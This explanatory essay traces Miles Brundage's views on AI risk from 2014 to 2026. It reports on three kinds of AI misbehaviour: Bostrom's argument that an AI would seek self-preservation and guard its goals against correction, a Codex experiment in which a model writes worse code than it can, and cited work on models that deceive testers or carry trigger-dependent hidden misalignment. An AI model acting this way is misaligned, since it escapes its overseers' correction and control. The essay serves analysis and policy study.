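# Miles Brundage on catastrophic AI risk and misalignment: how his views changed, 2014 to 2026

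## The 2015 review of Bostrom's Superintelligence and the argument it judged

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher. He earned his PhD at Arizona State University, then held a postdoctoral position at the University of Oxford, and worked from 2018 to 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. When he left, he said publicly that no lab was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. He now directs AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of AI companies.

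Since he was a student, Brundage has written about the chance that AI will cause a disaster. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of institutions. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers also sort these risks by cause, and the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists malicious use, accidental failures, competition that wears down safety standards, and loss of control over autonomous systems. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended, whatever the technical cause. One possible cause is misalignment, which means that the system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. These categories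 overlap. A misaligned system may cause an accident that engineers fix the same week, or it may be capable enough to prevent the fix.

Brundage's fullest early statement on catastrophic AI risk and misalignment is *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a book review in the journal *Futures*. It assesses *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Brundage, who was a doctoral student, submitted a first version in September 2014 and finished revising it in July 2015. By then Bill Gates and Elon Musk had praised the book, and a series of newspaper op-eds had tried to debunk them.

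### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system far more intelligent than humans in virtually all areas. He starts by claiming that such a system is possible and that AI is the most likely way to get one, ahead of genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces or sped-up emulations of human brains. Software has large advantages over brains because people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. Bostrom also borrows an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with that between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

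Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century but allowed that it could come considerably sooner or much later. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller also polled experts, whose estimates put the probability of machines that surpass people in nearly all respects by 2050 above 50% (Müller, 2014, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*).

Bostrom treats the speed at which a machine would go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

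rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

While human engineers do the improving, optimization power, the top of the fraction, rises slowly with budgets and hiring. At what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system becomes able to do most of that work itself, for instance by carrying out its own AI research. From then on, optimization power depends on how intelligent the system already is. In the simplest case, optimization power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays fixed, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If it rises faster than that, growth slows down even with the system working on itself full time. Passing the crossover point therefore produces an explosion only under certain assumptions about recalcitrance,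 which nobody had measured. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a moderate or fast one deserved serious attention.

Speed matters because a climb that takes decades gives competitors time to catch up and governments time to react. If the climb takes weeks, the first project to cross over may get so far ahead that nobody can check it. Bostrom argued that such a project could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

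According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can, with some caveats, go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence is only a measure of how well an agent achieves its goals. A very intelligent system therefore won't necessarily have sensible goals. Brundage gives the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose final goal is to count blades of grass in a yard, which is unlikely but not contradictory.

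The instrumental convergence thesis is the reason to think that a machine with a strange goal would interfere with the world around it, and so could do harm. It holds that some sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming smarter, and acquiring better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made the point with a program whose only aim is to win at chess. More resources would help it win, so, as he put it, the goal motivates "breaking into computers and robbing banks."

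From these steps, Bostrom argued that building a superintelligence would by default end in catastrophe. The system would have a lead that nobody could close, a goal that was at least slightly wrong, and a reason to protect itself and that goal from interference. It would do what people asked for, which is seldom exactly what they want. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI told to keep humans safe and happy that would "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips." Bostrom considered the obvious remedies, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and found most of them surprisingly dangerous.

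Müller, who had organised a conference on these risks with Bostrom, described the loss of control as "perhaps an existential risk for humanity." He also noticed that much of the work on preventing it assumed a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, "rather like us," when it might have no goals at all. Brundage did not take up this objection in his review, although both the orthogonality and convergence theses depend on the assumption.

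### What Brundage accepted and what he left open

Brundage thought the book was by far the best work on its subject. His main judgment was that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis," Bostrom's name for the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today.

Brundage was most definite about goals, writing that Bostrom "argues persuasively" that a superintelligent agent's final goals need great care to avoid catastrophe for humanity. He also accepted that the intuitive safety measures mostly fail, and noted that none of the better ones was detailed enough to implement soon.

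From there he concluded that research should start at once, without claiming that the danger was close. The op-ed writers had pointed to the limits of existing AI. Brundage replied that they had missed the point, because keeping highly intelligent systems safe was a big enough problem to justify serious work now, even if such systems might be "decades or more" away. This argument about lead time holds up well. The limits of AI in 2015 don't refute it, because a critic would have to show that the safety problem is easy or that early work would be useless.

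Brundage declined to give a verdict on the fast takeoff. Bostrom's book "hardly settles the issue," he wrote, and he cited three sceptics whose objections concern different parts of the fraction. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is just a name for having many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it." Hanson also argued that innovation is spread across the world, and he saw no plausible way for one project to outrun everyone else combined. The researcher Katja Grace, who also commented on a draft of the review, doubted the link between effort and results. She found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, suspected that recalcitrance would rise because AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. The same wall, he suggested,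 might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

These objections are not equally strong. Grace's finding bears on the crossover point only indirectly, because funding is a rough measure of effort and doubling a field's budget does not double the speed at which its researchers think. Bengio offered his wall as a hypothesis and said nobody could do better than an informed guess. Hanson's point seems the most damaging to Bostrom, because it casts doubt on a single winner even if overall progress is very fast. Brundage did not rank the objections. He thought settling the matter would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far anyone can improve it, and he was not sure such an account would ever come. He saw an intelligence explosion as a possibility worth strong consideration and research.

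This makes his position a little less consistent than his praise suggests. In the review's abstract, he credits Bostrom with showing that superintelligent machines will create catastrophic risks "if not properly managed." But the case for catastrophe *by default* depends on the two steps Brundage left open. If a system with a badly chosen goal improves slowly, among rivals of similar strength, people have some chance of noticing the problem and correcting it. Strictly, Brundage endorsed only the weaker claim that an intelligence explosion would probably go very badly if nobody had worked out the goals beforehand. He seems to have been aware of this difference. He recommended the book even to readers who expect no dominant superintelligence, because he thought it helps with the design of less powerful systems. And when he quoted Bostrom's description of AI safety as the "essential task of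 our age," he put "if not necessarily" in front of it.

In explaining orthogonality, Brundage also made a remark that looks odd today, that with a designed artifact like AI "we have control over its motivational system." This was an ordinary view in 2015, when the hard part was thought to be choosing the right goal, which the developer would then install. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly described the proposed solution as programming the AI to want what we want before it improves beyond our control. "Misalignment" now also covers a failure Brundage did not discuss, in which developers ask for the right thing but training produces a system that pursues something else.

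Brundage's sharpest criticism was about policy. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that society should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. Brundage found this "hard to disagree with" but not very useful, since Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to slow or how. Bostrom also wanted AI projects to collaborate. Brundage asked how anyone would get companies in a competitive market to invest in one another, or make engineering cultures more careful, and found no answer in the book. Bostrom's "common good principle" was that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, and Brundage pointed out that people had long been calling for values in the governance of technology. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn derived considerations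 that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy, which is a step closer to what Brundage was asking for.

Brundage briefly offered his own suggestion that designing and governing AI more democratically might be important "regardless of whether superintelligence comes to fruition," because AI already affected billions of people every day.

### The limits of machine ethics

The idea that good engineering would not be enough goes back to Brundage's 2014 paper *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, which examined the proposal to make intelligent systems safe by building ethics into them. The paper came out of a conference that Bostrom and Müller organised in Oxford in December 2012.

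Brundage conceded that machine ethics may make good behaviour more probable in some situations, but he denied that it can guarantee it, for three reasons. The first is the nature of ethics. People's principles conflict and no moral theory commands general agreement, so programmers have no finished specification to copy. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly concluded from thought experiments in moral philosophy that it is difficult to specify what we want. The second reason is the limited computing power of any real agent. A machine that judges an act by its consequences has to stop tracing them somewhere, and the harm may lie just past that point. The third is the complexity of the world, which keeps producing cases that nobody planned for. Faster computers would ease the second problem but not the first, and Müller described the limitations Brundage had found as "deeply rooted in the nature of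 ethics itself."

A guarantee is a demanding standard, which engineers cannot meet even for a bridge. The argument is good against relying on machine ethics alone, but it leaves plenty of room for machine ethics as one safeguard among several. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues later surveyed the case for and against the field in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* and found good initial reasons to pursue it, along with risks to manage.

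Brundage also argued that even if somebody "solved" machine ethics at a technical level, that would not be sufficient for good social outcomes, and this conclusion matters more for the rest of his career. A perfectly well-behaved machine would still leave open who owns it, who loses work to it, and what to do about a competitor who leaves the ethics out. A researcher who believes this will want to work on institutions, and Brundage's complaint that Bostrom's policy chapters were thin follows directly from it.

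### Where he stood in 2015

Brundage liked to make dated predictions and grade them in public, so his view of how near advanced AI was is easier to track than most. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, where 0 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.25. His calculation includes a sub-forecast that he had said he was leaving out, and without it the score is about 0.21. In all his errors, he had expected too much progress.

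In the published review, finalised in July 2015, Brundage wrote that advanced AI might be decades away or more. On 8 January 2016 he wrote on Twitter that he no longer thought massive progress within about ten years implausible, and that it "now seems plausible enough to plan for." The two statements are compatible, but "no longer" shows that he had changed his mind. The following month he analysed AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, and found that extra hardware alone had raised it from amateur to professional strength. He concluded that humans may occupy a fairly small band in the range of possible skill, and that "human-level" is not a magical stopping point. Yudkowsky had made the same point with his village idiot example, and Brundage's analysis added some data to support it. Brundage also cautioned that the field had general methods for building narrow systems, and that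 progress on those did not entail much progress towards general ones.

Brundage gave no probability of catastrophe in the review or in these posts. The closest he came was a 95% forecast that 2017 would end without human-level AI, which he later called a freebie. He could still argue for a good deal of precaution, because he held that underestimating technical progress carries bigger risks than overestimating it. He reasoned that most of what people should do if they expect rapid progress, such as more safety and policy research or a better social safety net, is worth doing anyway.

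He had in mind an accident on an enormous scale, caused by a powerful system with carelessly chosen goals. The review hardly mentions misuse. Brundage came a little closer to the subject in December 2015, in a post welcoming the launch of OpenAI. The founders wanted to spread AI as widely as they safely could, and he observed that wide diffusion is not straightforwardly better than keeping the technology in fewer hands under particular safety constraints. He also described an "AI arms race," by which he meant companies outbidding one another for researchers. He liked OpenAI's nonprofit status because it would have no shareholders to question the balance it struck between performance and safety.

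Brundage thought many people besides AI researchers should share the responsibility. When the White House announced a series of AI workshops in May 2016, he welcomed them but published a long list of suggested improvements. He worried about how heavily corporations were represented among the participants, and wanted the organisers to invite unions, consumer groups and privacy groups. He had also heard from people working on long-term safety that the workshop on safety and control might exclude their concerns, so he asked for them to be invited too, naming MIRI. He wanted ordinary citizens to take part as well, and to be paid for their time. He had seen this work at a NASA-funded forum in Phoenix and Boston, where he led one table's discussion as local residents debated what the agency should do about asteroids.

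## Misuse, competition and misalignment in the OpenAI work, 2018 to 2024

Brundage wrote his review of Bostrom's book alone, but from 2018 to 2024 he mostly wrote with other people, sometimes dozens of them, and usually as an employee of OpenAI. The company had products and a reputation to protect, and it probably reviewed what its staff published. These documents are good evidence of what he worked on and was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of how he ranked the risks, because people often sign a joint report while thinking it focuses on the wrong danger. His place in the list of authors, which ranges from first to fiftieth, helps a little in judging how closely each document reflects his own views.

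### Misuse

Three years after the review, Brundage led a 26-author report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Brundage signed it as a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State, though three of his co-authors were at OpenAI.

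*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It sorts the threats into three domains: digital security (cyberattacks), physical security (attacks with drones and other robots) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked recordings). In all three, AI weakens the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its quality. A fraudster can send a million identical emails, almost all of which fail, or spend days researching one victim and write a message that seems to come from a colleague. If software does the research and writing, the fraudster can send a tailored message to everybody.

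One of the report's scenarios is set at a ministry in Berlin. Late at night, a cleaning robot of the same make as the ministry's own drives into the underground car park. It waits for two of the ministry's robots to come through on patrol, follows them into a service lift and parks beside them in the utility room. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors with the others until its camera identifies the finance minister. It then heads straight for her, and a bomb inside it explodes when it gets close, killing her and wounding staff nearby. Investigators trace the robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and they have no other leads.

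The robot isn't very clever and does exactly what its owner wants, unlike Bostrom's superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. The scenario also falls far short of a catastrophe with mass deaths. Brundage and his colleagues thought the largest harms, such as attacks on facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely, because the organisations with the most to lose would get the best defences first. They worried more about attacks on individuals, small businesses and poor states, and they expected manipulation of people to be much harder to stop than hacking of machines.

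Brundage and his co-authors left accidents to the separate field of AI safety. They also excluded mass unemployment, wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast, and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers. They still described the threats from races and runaway conflicts as "real, important, and urgent," so their focus on misuse does not show that Brundage now considered it the bigger danger. At the end of the paper, they used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to raise a worry about misuse, that somebody might deliberately give a dangerous goal to a powerful system they had hacked or built.

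The report also discussed whether AI researchers, who normally put their papers and code online, should sometimes assess the risks first and restrict access. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In May it released a version with 355 million, together with sample text from all four so that other researchers could practise detecting it. The 774-million version followed in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

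In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained the delay and reported what OpenAI had learned from it. Brundage is listed second, in order of contribution. The company had feared that people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. Its staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found minimal evidence of misuse. Some forum users had discussed misuse, apparently because of press coverage of the first release, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May.

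Tests of the model's capabilities were less comforting. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from each model's output and showed them to people. About 66% found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible. For the two largest versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. A simple detector distinguished GPT-2's unrestricted output from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% on the largest model, though its accuracy depended on how the text had been generated. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly.

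GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared, but hardly anybody seemed to be using it that way. It is hard to tell whether the danger was small all along or the delay gave people time to prepare, because there was no second GPT-2, released all at once, to compare with. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that they could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing. Two groups of students reproduced the model during the nine months, and one of them published its version, which limits how much the delay can have achieved.

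OpenAI's decision started a years-long argument about publication, and Brundage and the company were still disputing its history in 2025. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release as a method that some people still recommend but warns about leaks, citing Stability AI's attempt at something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, whose weights were on the internet 12 days later. Anyone can now download models that write far better than GPT-2.

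### Competition between labs

A lab that holds back a model for nine months gives its rivals that time to overtake it. The misuse report had not covered this competitive pressure, which Brundage took up in July 2019 with two OpenAI colleagues. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than the public would want, and even less than the companies themselves would like. Brundage was the second of three authors, so he probably contributed substantially to the reasoning.

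In most industries, customers avoid dangerous products, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish carelessness. Askell and colleagues thought all three pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for safety, and even its developers find this difficult. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Few rules were aimed at AI in 2019, and a regulator would need detailed technical knowledge to write good ones. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the very worst disasters in its plans.

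Competition makes this worse if being first is valuable. When one lab cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. This corner-cutting, in which labs skip safety or security work to keep up, can continue until winning is barely worth the risk.

The paper sets out the problem using letters for the payoffs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Two labs each choose to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets 5. If only one is hasty, it gets 9 and the other gets 1, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that takes 20 from each lab. That expected loss of 2 leaves the hasty lab with 7 and the careful one with −1. If both are hasty, each gets 5 again, but the chance of disaster is 20%, and the expected loss of 4 leaves each with 1.

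| | Both careful | One hasty, one careful | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Expected result if a disaster costs each lab 20 | 5 each | hasty 7, careful −1 | 1 each |
| Expected result if a disaster costs each lab 50 | 5 each | hasty 4, careful −4 | −5 each |

With a cost of 20, a lab does better by being hasty, whatever the other lab does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of −1 if its rival is hasty. Both labs therefore choose haste, even if neither is malicious or stupid, and get 1 each instead of the 5 each they would get if both were careful.

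If each lab's own loss from a disaster rises to 50, perhaps because of tougher liability laws, care becomes the better choice. Against a careful rival, care now brings 5 and haste 4. Against a hasty rival, care brings −4 and haste −5. The better choice changes from haste to care when the loss reaches 40. A lab that thinks it would lose 20 when it would really lose 50 would still choose haste. Askell and colleagues similarly noted that companies may fail to cooperate without intending to.

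They listed five things that make a lab more likely to cooperate: trusting the other labs more, gaining more when everyone is careful, losing less if it alone is careful, gaining less if it alone is hasty, and losing more when everyone is hasty. In the example, trust doesn't help on its own, because a lab gains 2 more from haste even when it is certain its rival will be careful. Trust starts to matter when the labs face this choice repeatedly. A lab that breaks an agreement gains 2 once, but then loses 4 in every later round if its rival notices and stops being careful in response.

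The analysis depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first, and the authors conceded that this may not exist. Companies that enter a market late often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. To study a bad case, the authors also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they didn't believe this. The paper therefore describes how a safety race could happen without estimating how likely one is.

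In the next year's report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) tried to address the problem of undetected cheating. They wanted AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check. An inspector can tell whether a company has kept a promise to follow published rules for handling data, for example, but a promise to act in society's interests is too vague for anyone to catch a company breaking it. If labs can check one another's safety claims, a careful lab has less reason to fear that its rivals are secretly neglecting safety, and regulators and customers can reward it for being careful.

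The report made ten recommendations. The first was for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, the field Brundage now works in. Others called for developers to share information about accidents and for at least one lab to measure in detail the computing power used by a single project. The report warned that checking claims isn't enough, because some important claims can't be checked and someone still has to change the incentives. In the two-lab example, that means increasing what the labs stand to lose from a disaster.

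This report is the best guide to Brundage's own opinions among his joint work from these years. It has 59 authors, and according to a note, most of them don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The exceptions are the corresponding authors, and Brundage is listed first among them.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Even with better incentives, a lab has to know how to build a system that does what people want. In July 2021 OpenAI published a small experiment on this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public computer code. Brundage is the fiftieth of 58 authors, so readers can infer little about his views from the paper, except that he put his name to a document that treated misalignment as a measurable problem.

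The paper defines misalignment in a way that separates it from incompetence. Informally, a model is misaligned if it can do a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to. The word is in quotation marks because it's unclear whether such a model intends anything. A more exact version gives sufficient conditions. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and it can both produce A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model that can't write a working program is incompetent, and more training may fix that.

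For the test, they used 158 short programming problems, each with a description and a set of automatic checks. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three correctly solved examples, three buggy ones, or none. Some prompts also told it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. Then they ran the checks on its code.

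Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap. This is likely because Codex was trained to continue text in the most probable way, and on GitHub, bad code probably tends to come with more bad code.

The experiment strongly supports the first condition, because the same model wrote better programs when the examples were good. The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because the authors assumed, without testing it, that a little extra training would enable Codex to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had merely confused the model, but thought this unlikely because its training data contained plenty of poor code. They concluded from the trend with model size that this sort of misalignment would probably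 persist or get worse as models grew. That is a lot to conclude from one example, but it would be serious if true, since people usually expect a product's faults to shrink as the product improves.

Chen and colleagues did not think Codex itself was likely to cause significant harm this way. They worried that a much more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write code that looks fine even on careful inspection but does something harmful. Brundage's 2015 review did not cover this kind of failure. OpenAI had trained Codex to write probable code rather than the good code the company wanted.

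Coding models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes how they can still exploit hints in their surroundings in ways that conflict with their developers' intentions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only when a prompt contains certain triggers.

By 2023, Brundage was co-authoring proposals for government regulation that covered loss of control as well as misuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed special rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Brundage was one of its 24 authors but not one of the six lead authors, and according to a note in the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

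The authors gave four examples of dangerous capabilities. A model might help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, or evade human control by deceiving people. The authors did not rank the four or give probabilities, and said that existing models did not yet seem to pose risks this severe. They called it unclear whether models would come to evade control through deception but "rash to dismiss the possibility," and noted that some researchers consider it the default outcome of current training methods.

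Listing misuse and loss of control together makes practical sense because they share a technical cause. Anderljung and colleagues described reliable control of a powerful model's behaviour as a largely unsolved problem. A developer who can't make a model follow instructions dependably can't count on it to refuse to help a terrorist, and users had already found prompts that got around the refusals. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test what a model can do and how controllable it is, including whether it can deceive its testers, and to let outside experts examine it before release.

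They also had less faith in voluntary action than Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had in 2019. The earlier paper had looked mainly for ways the industry could cooperate, though it saw a role for regulation. The 2023 authors said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, and possibly even to develop one. A licence required only for release might come too late, because thieves could steal the model first. Meta had recently offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. But the authors thought that licensing could be excessive for the AI systems of 2023, and wanted to reserve it for models that could do much more harm.

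## The 2024 departure statement that nobody is ready for AGI

On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of that week. He was then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board, which he described as essentially his dream job. He explained the decision and set out his views on AI policy at length in a post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote it alone, but he was still an employee, and he thanked 29 people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for comments on drafts.

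### What "ready" meant

Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time.

Brundage thought the term "AGI" was too binary, and his team had been working on a scale of levels instead. He defined being ready for AGI as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." A lab could therefore be ready for this year's models but not for next year's.

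He also distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. A lab might do everything right and the world still be unready, because nobody could make the lab's competitors do the same. This is close to his 2014 argument that well-behaved machines would not be enough for good social outcomes.

Brundage qualified this by writing that whether the company and the world are ready now is a different question from whether they are "on track to be ready at the relevant time." He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute that neither was ready, which is plausible, since nobody had yet built AGI.

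Some press coverage omitted this distinction. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, quoted the warning and the remark about OpenAI's leaders but left out the qualification in the rest of the sentence. Futurism called Brundage "unequivocal" about the lack of preparation. The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the whole passage in Obsolete's *End of an Era* and found the clarification "less than reassuring." His reaction is fair, because Brundage also wrote that the remaining gaps were big enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

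He said the answer to the "on track" question depended on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI capabilities developed and how difficult safety turned out to be. On culture, he considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction. The difficulty of safety could outweigh the other factors, since a careful and well-regulated lab could still fail if safety is very hard, and a mediocre culture and weak laws might be enough if it is easy. Brundage did not say how hard he expected safety to be, and he gave no probability of catastrophe.

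### Why he left and whom he told to stay

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he could not tell which mattered most. First, he struggled to publish on everything he thought important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles. He accepted that companies may set some limits on publishing, and had helped write OpenAI's own, but said "for me the constraints have become too much." Second, he wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Third, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told the executives and the board what gaps he saw, and thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

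He still advised many or most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. He reasoned that because regulation determined very little about frontier AI, a great deal depended on the staff's choices and the company's culture. In a farewell message, which Obsolete reproduced, he told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up when they thought the company could do better, and that people almost always overestimate how much doing so will hurt them. He also warned that they had limited time to improve OpenAI's culture and processes before much more powerful systems arrived.

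Jan Leike had left very differently five months earlier. He was OpenAI's head of alignment and, with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had led its Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling superintelligence. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities until they "reached a breaking point." OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike still said he believed his colleagues could change the culture and was counting on them to do it, and he didn't tell them to follow him.

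Two years later, Yoshua Bengio, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion Brundage had cited in 2015, gave the opposite advice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that no company was prepared to build AI safely, which is nearly what Brundage had said. Bengio granted that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

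Brundage and Bengio disagree mostly about whether careful employees can change what a lab does. If they can, an exodus of safety staff leaves the least cautious people in charge; otherwise, those who stay are helping the lab race. Bengio was also writing after incidents in which developers had lost control of AI agents, so his letter doesn't show that Brundage's advice was wrong when he gave it.

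### Protest or career choice

Brundage left OpenAI at a time when many people working on safety were leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety there remained, Fortune (2024) reported that August. OpenAI also broke up Brundage's own team. The economists, who had been part of it until recently, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage did not say whether he decided to leave before or after OpenAI planned this. The departures have continued, and when OpenAI merged safety into research in July 2026, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called it the latest in a long line of exits and disbandments.

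Lovely suspected that Brundage's departure was a muted protest. He pointed to reports that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company, and recalled that its nonprofit status had helped attract Brundage. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage was concerned at first but came to accept it. Lovely also quoted a Twitter user who reasoned that if Brundage had finished advising the executives, they must not have been listening. This doesn't really follow, because an adviser can have made his main points and think the remaining work lies elsewhere, which is what Brundage said.

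Lovely also made a more ingenious suggestion, that Brundage had a reason to be polite whatever he thought of OpenAI, as long as he believed its culture could still improve. A public attack would have scared away the people most likely to improve it. That may be true, but then his politeness is not evidence either way of what he thought, and Lovely accepted that Brundage might have had few complaints.

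Meyer offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years while hiring senior policy people with government experience, and that losing the economists may have been "a final straw." Brundage's post does not mention this, and he did not immediately answer Meyer's request for comment. If Meyer was right, Brundage's grievance was about his position in the company and had little to do with whether its models were safe.

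Business Insider focused on the disagreement over publication, which Brundage's own words best support. His one clear complaint about OpenAI was that it limited what he could publish. Otherwise, he described a career choice. He did not say he was leaving because OpenAI neglected safety. When he wrote that companies may give safety too little attention, he added that this was not a comment specifically about OpenAI.

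His silence on OpenAI's safety record isn't strong evidence that he was content with it. The company had offered his next project funding, computing credits and early access to models, and he had not yet decided whether to accept. In March 2025 he publicly accused OpenAI of "rewriting" the history of GPT-2's release (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*), and some readers took this as a clue to why he had left. The accusation shows that he was willing to attack the company after leaving, but it can't establish why he resigned five months earlier.

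### The argument about catastrophe

In his 2015 review, Brundage had mainly discussed a single powerful system with a badly chosen goal. By 2024 he expected, and worried, that dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within "the next few years at most," a problem that one careful leader can't solve. He also thought there was too little time to build entirely new institutions, so he wanted governments to use their existing legal powers and to implement the EU's AI Act well.

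Brundage repeated the point from his 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield that companies cut corners when they can't verify what their rivals are doing. He granted that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but thought it irresponsible to rely on them for dangers that are new, ambiguous, spread thinly over many people, or very unlikely but enormous.

An invented example shows the problem with very unlikely dangers. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so society should spend $1 billion to remove the risk. But a company worth $157 billion, OpenAI's valuation at the time, can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is at most $157 million, so spending $1 billion would look like a waste of money to the company.

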